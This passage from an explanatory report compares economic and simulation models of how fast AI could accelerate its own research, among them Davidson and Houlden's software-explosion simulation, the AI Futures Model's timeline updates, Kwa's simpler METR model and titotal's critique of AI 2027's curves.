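Later evidence has weakened the second of these arguments most. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, and OpenAI's loss record shows a sharp change, though neither shows runaway acceleration. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate that the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger now looks too pessimistic, at least for Anthropic. If the product is just under 0.5, the loop needs to be a little over twice as strong.

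Naam's other arguments have held up better. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its finding does not show that AI has sped up messier research as much. His point about resources closely matches Cotra's third step, in which the labour speed-up must keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Both accept this requirement, but they disagree about whether AI researchers will improve quickly enough to meet it.

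### Why one measurement does not give the slope

A speed-up measured at one date shows how much AI has helped so far, compared with having no AI. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much research effort rises with the next small gain in capability. The same measured speed-up is consistent with many different sizes of that rise.

Suppose two companies have both reached a tenfold labour speed-up after their models gained 20 index points. For simplicity, assume research effort rises in proportion to labour.

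| Index points gained | Speed-up at company X | Speed-up at company Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |

At company X, each point raised research effort by about 17 per cent at first but by only 7 per cent later, so X has fallen below the 15 per cent threshold. Company Y started below the threshold and is now above it. An evaluator who visited both companies at the end would measure the same speed-up at each, an average of 12 per cent a point over the 20 points.

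Cunningham and colleagues expect the slope to be rising, as at company Y. It could fall later if experiments become scarce or if AI does the remaining tasks badly.

Two measurements of the productivity gain would be better than one, but only if both were accurate and capability were measured accurately too. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in labour productivity in March 2026 and a twelvefold gain in the autumn. Over those seven months, Anthropic's capability index, AECI, would have risen by about 17 points at METR's recent trend of 29 points a year, a figure dprkay reads from the chart. Productivity would then have risen by 7 per cent per point. If the index had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have risen by only about 9 points, and the same productivity gain would amount to 13 per cent per point. Anthropic's index may also use different units from Epoch AI's, in which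 case neither percentage is directly comparable with the 15 per cent threshold.

The condition also assumes that outside inputs stay fixed. Anthropic's computing power has been growing, so part of any rise in research output between two dates comes from the extra computing power.

METR's estimate that the growth rate doubled compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it doesn't show whether growth is still accelerating. The pace could have risen once and then held steady, or it could have risen every month. The difference matters because Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year only if the acceleration compounds.

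Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the slope with a randomised trial. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same number of people and computing power for experiments. If the models were one index point apart, the difference in research output would be an estimate of the slope. The trial would need many teams because the effect might be only a few per cent, and the company would have to repeat it with later models to find out whether the slope was rising.

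## Simulations of how fast and how far AI would improve

Even if a company knew how strong the loop is today, it would not know how that strength will change as AI improves. Modellers try to estimate this with simulations that step forward in time. At each step, they calculate how much research a company does, how much that research raises efficiency, and how much research the better AI can then do. Since most of the inputs are uncertain, modellers usually run a simulation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, then count how often each outcome occurs.

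### Starting from full automation

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's simulation for Forethought, from August 2025, begins when a company hands all its AI research to AI. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The simulation assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

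Labour and experiment compute combine in Cobb–Douglas form, with a weight w on experiments. Labour grows in proportion to A, so the research production equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(p−β), where p = λ(1−w)

The effective returns to research are r_c = p/β, which is the usual r multiplied by labour's weight. Progress accelerates if r_c is above 1. The central values of λ = 0.6, w = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give p = 0.3 and r_c = 1.2.

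Each run draws four inputs:

- the initial speed-up in software progress compared with 2020–2024, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8;
- the effective returns r_c, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2;
- the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace;
- p, from 0.15 to 0.6 with a median of 0.3.

Davidson and Houlden compared several methods of estimating the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers' guesses imply software progress about 10 times as fast when they considered the total effect, and 28 times as fast when they considered each source of improvement separately. The simulation's equation gives 15. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate some work. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

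They chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. Cotra estimates that software progress at Anthropic was already two to three times as fast in October 2026, well before full automation, so a speed-up of 2 at full automation, the bottom of the range, now looks too low.

The estimate of r_c starts from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and goes through five adjustments.

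| Step | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Better models help more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Gains from prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final figure depends more on the adjustments than on the data. The first adjustment doubles the estimate, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final figure would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. To allow for experiments, Davidson and Houlden reduce the estimate by only a quarter, reasoning that past growth in computing power did not let companies run more near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill instead divide r by three to correct for the same problem, which would bring the final figure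 to about 0.5.

### How far software could improve

When r_c is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date in the basic equation. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r_c by the same amount each time A doubles, so that r_c reaches zero at the limit of what software can do on a fixed stock of chips. They estimate that limit by comparing AI training with human learning.

They suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 arithmetic operations to train. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 while growing up, so AI training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of 100 to 1 million times for the possible gain.

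Human learning is not at the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list these possible gains beyond it:

- more training data relative to the size of the brain, 10 to 100,000 times;
- data more relevant to the job, 3 to 10 times;
- better data, 3 to 300 times;
- freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals, 3 to 100 times;
- combining the best features of different people's brains, 3 to 10 times;
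- better learning algorithms, 3 to 30 times;
- faster communication between AI systems than language allows, 3 to 10 times.

The first item comes from a scaling rule for language models, which recommends about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, but if it did, a system could reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less computation. Davidson and Houlden say the ranges for the physical constraints and learning algorithms are hard to know.

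The gains multiply to 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of this range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten below human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. They treat each factor of ten as a year of AI progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

Even the bottom of that range far exceeds past gains. Gundlach and colleagues could account for just under four factors of ten between 2012 and 2023. The comparison with the brain suggests that large gains are possible, but it doesn't show that AI researchers could find them without more chips.

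### One run by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that A has recently doubled every three months and that software accounts for half of all AI progress. A year of overall progress then equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings of A. At the median distance to the limit, 11 years of overall progress, A can double 88 times.

An initial speed-up of 8 shortens the first doubling to 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days. After each doubling, the simulation applies two rules:

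next doubling time = last doubling time · 2^(p(1/r_c − 1))

new r_c = old r_c − 1.2/88

With p = 0.3 and r_c = 1.2, the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes 96.6 per cent as long as the first, or 11.0 days. The calculation then repeats with r_c reduced to 1.186. The table shows later doublings.

| Doublings so far | Years of progress | Months elapsed | r_c | Days for next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
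| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 9.2 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.00 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.7 |
| 35 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17 |
| 47 | 5.9 | 24.2 | 0.56 | 67 |

Progress accelerates for less than five months, and the doubling time never falls by more than a quarter. Most of the speed therefore comes from the initial jump. The first year brings 4.4 years of progress, equivalent to raising effective compute about 27,000-fold, and the second brings only about a year and a half. Without a limit on software, the same inputs would make A infinite after 11 months.

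Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most for the first year.

| Input changed | Low value | Years of progress | High value | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 4 | 2.4 | 16 | 5.9 |
| Effective returns r_c | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Distance to the limit, in years | 6 | 3.4 | 16 | 5.2 |

The returns to research have by far the largest effect. The distance to the limit, which has the weakest evidence, matters much less over one year, though it determines how far AI eventually improves.

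### How often the runs explode

In 57 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulation runs, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year or less, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. At least three years of progress happen within four months in 41 per cent of runs, and at least ten years in 12 per cent. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either an efficiency gain of about thirty orders of magnitude or a new kind of AI that improves without much more effective compute.

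They cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million much better ones, each thinking four times as fast.

Two variants give similar shares of simulations in which three years of progress happen in one. The share stays at 57 per cent if a company has to use some of its gains to shorten training runs, and rises to 59 per cent if AI takes over research gradually over five years. In the gradual variant, the share with ten years of progress in one also rises, from 18 to 32 per cent, probably because the inputs differ. This variant begins earlier, when software is further from its limits, so Davidson and Houlden raised the median r_c to 1.7 and set the limits a further factor of 1,000 away.

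The results depend on the simulation's assumptions of a large initial jump and no new chips. More chips would speed up progress, and any step that still needed people would slow it down.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 instead starts with present-day AI and follows a leading company through three stages.

1. *Automating coding.* This ends with an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
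2. *Automating research taste.* This ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. *The explosion.* AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The developers define this as being further above the best humans than the best humans are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

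The same equations apply in every stage. With N as coding labour, the number of useful experiments the company can run is:

X = [w · (E^0.65)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · (N^0.5)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 allow for diminishing returns to more computing power and to more coders working at once. Multiplying X by research taste gives research effort R.

The median value of σ is about 0.87, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite factor. The developers' 90 per cent interval for this factor runs from 2 to about 200. Coding tasks substitute for one another even less easily, with a σ of about 0.33. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve continues past 100 per cent so that AI eventually does them all.

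Better coding therefore adds less and less as experiments become scarce. This limit doesn't apply to taste, because taste multiplies X. The third stage depends mainly on whether there is a taste-only singularity.

The date of the automated coder depends most on how quickly METR's time horizons grow, whether each doubling comes faster than the last, and what time horizon an automated coder needs. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how fast taste improves with effective compute.

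With Lifland's settings in December 2025, improvements in research taste alone were enough to keep progress accelerating in 38 per cent of runs. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. Even so, half of his runs went from automated coder to superintelligence within about five years, because the company kept getting more chips.

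### A forecast that moved by years

This model's predecessor was the *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. Its central settings put a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028. When the developers rebuilt the model in December 2025, the date for the same milestone moved to about 2032. They attributed about two years of the delay to smaller gains from early automation. In the old model, they had also overlooked diminishing returns to research, so a constant speed-up in research would have permanently raised the growth rate of efficiency.

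The forecasts then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mostly because time horizons were growing faster than expected. In August 2026 he gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, the earliest estimate in the group.

METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted a much bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the assessment that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also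 put the probability that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

They compared several ways of predicting when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend reported labour speed-ups exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | late 2027 |
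| Extend the growing research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming a software explosion | during 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. In the runs that match the November figure, AI typically reaches the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. TasteVal makes that plausible, at least for well-defined research problems.

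These dates are less independent than they look, because several depend on data from Anthropic, and the labour speed-ups come from its own staff. If an equation in the model is wrong, selecting runs that match the November figure may favour inputs that compensate for the error. Lifland and colleagues say the model was wrong and looked for reasons, but reached no strong conclusion.

The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. It follows if AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling in logarithmic terms, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. METR's wider range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. At the low end, the August forecasts would need far less revision.

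Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks much of the change should have come months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about their own progress.

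### Why other models give different answers

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. In the version published by Open Philanthropy, his best guess was that doing all the tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 per cent of them. His simulation, which included rising investment and AI's work to improve chips and software, gave a median of three years for the transition.

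This figure depends on the starting point. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20 per cent of all tasks, it would already be speeding up its own improvement. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, also estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of AI research tasks to being able to do all of them. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that this would take less than a year, 30 per cent that it would take less than three years and 70 per cent that it would take less than ten.

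Davidson's model, with its original settings, predicted full automation around 2040. Later data on computing power and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s without any change to the equations. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* found that lowering the duplication parameter from 0.7 to 0.1 adds five years to the best-guess forecast, while a commenter who used other settings found that it adds two or three.

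In February 2026, Thomas Kwa tried the opposite approach to the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has only eight. With α as the share of research tasks AI can do, its equations are:

dA/dt = [L/(1−α)]^a · E^b · A^(1−β)

α = 1 / (1 + (H/(T·A))^v)

Here a and b measure how much labour and computing power contribute to research, and H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Kwa uses the same figure for the growth of E and T. The exponent v determines how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Across the range of v he considers, going from half the tasks to 73 per cent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

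Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions: AI never does quite all the work, tasks can't substitute for one another, and research taste has no separate role. The median run still reaches 99 per cent automation in late 2032. By 2035, efficiency has risen between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold in most runs.

These gains don't require an intelligence explosion, because computing power and the workforce keep growing. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponent on labour is about 0.2, so 99 per cent automation alone raises research effort only about 2.6-fold. More computing power contributes most of the rest. A software explosion would have to happen without growth in computing power, so the model provides little evidence about whether one is possible.

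| Model | Period covered | Important omissions | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI doing 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | detail on progress after full automation | 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | after full automation | new chips, delays caused by people | 57% chance of three years' progress in one |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | present-day AI to superintelligence | research on chips, wider economy | automated coder in 2029 or 2030, before manual adjustments |
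| METR, February 2026 | present-day AI to 99% automation | research taste, wider economy | late 2032 |

The four results therefore estimate different things. Davidson and Houlden start roughly where Kwa stops, and their probability does not indicate the date. The AI Futures Model covers both periods, but it leaves out the feedback through chips and the economy that Davidson included in 2023. *GATE* also includes investment, hardware research and the cost of expanding production quickly. Lifland adjusted by hand for the AI Futures Model's omission, which was one of his reasons for raising the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43 to 60 per cent.

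### Guesses that look like results

A simulation can turn a few guesses into a smooth probability curve that looks like a measurement. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, makes this criticism in the most detail. It concerns the 2025 forecast behind AI 2027, especially one of its curves for the growth of time horizons.

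On that curve, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting length. As titotal points out, even an AI system that started with a horizon of a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The modellers gave this curve a probability of about 40 per cent but didn't vary the 10 per cent figure, although it is one of the most important inputs in the model.

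titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66 per cent faster than in 2022 because of AI, although one of the forecasters had himself estimated only 3 to 30 per cent. In another test, titotal fitted two different curves to METR's data about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data could not decide between them, so the forecast depended on the choice of curve.

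Lifland checked the critique before publication, agreed with some of it and promised changes. He dropped one argument for the curve, varied the 10 per cent figure in a later version, and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's actual runs. He and his colleagues still defend using judgement, because they argue that forecasters have to rely on intuition in any case, and a model lets others see each guess and change it.

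That defence is reasonable, but it supports using a model to explore assumptions more than trusting its dates. The December 2025 version had the same weakness. METR notes that changing the assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon becomes could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left time horizons out of his model for this reason, and suspects that they are too poorly defined to settle the question.

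The developers largely accepted this point in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It adds two methods, based on AI company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The second is the developers' favourite. In its simplest form, this method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals until coding is fast enough to count as automated.

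For this, Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The speed-up minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the threshold to 32 adds less than four months, so the result is much less sensitive to the threshold. It remains sensitive to the current speed-up. Kokotajlo's evidence for that ranged from METR's figures of 1.04 to 1.2 up to the figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff survey.

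The same update made the model simulate training runs explicitly, which slowed the explosion somewhat. Davidson and Houlden's allowance for retraining barely changed their results, so how a model represents a delay can matter as much as whether it includes one. They call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

Comparing forecasts with events has helped only a little so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The original forecast may therefore prove more accurate than the more careful model that replaced it, even though titotal's objections to the original's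 equations still hold. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that the older data contain almost none of the effect he wants to predict.
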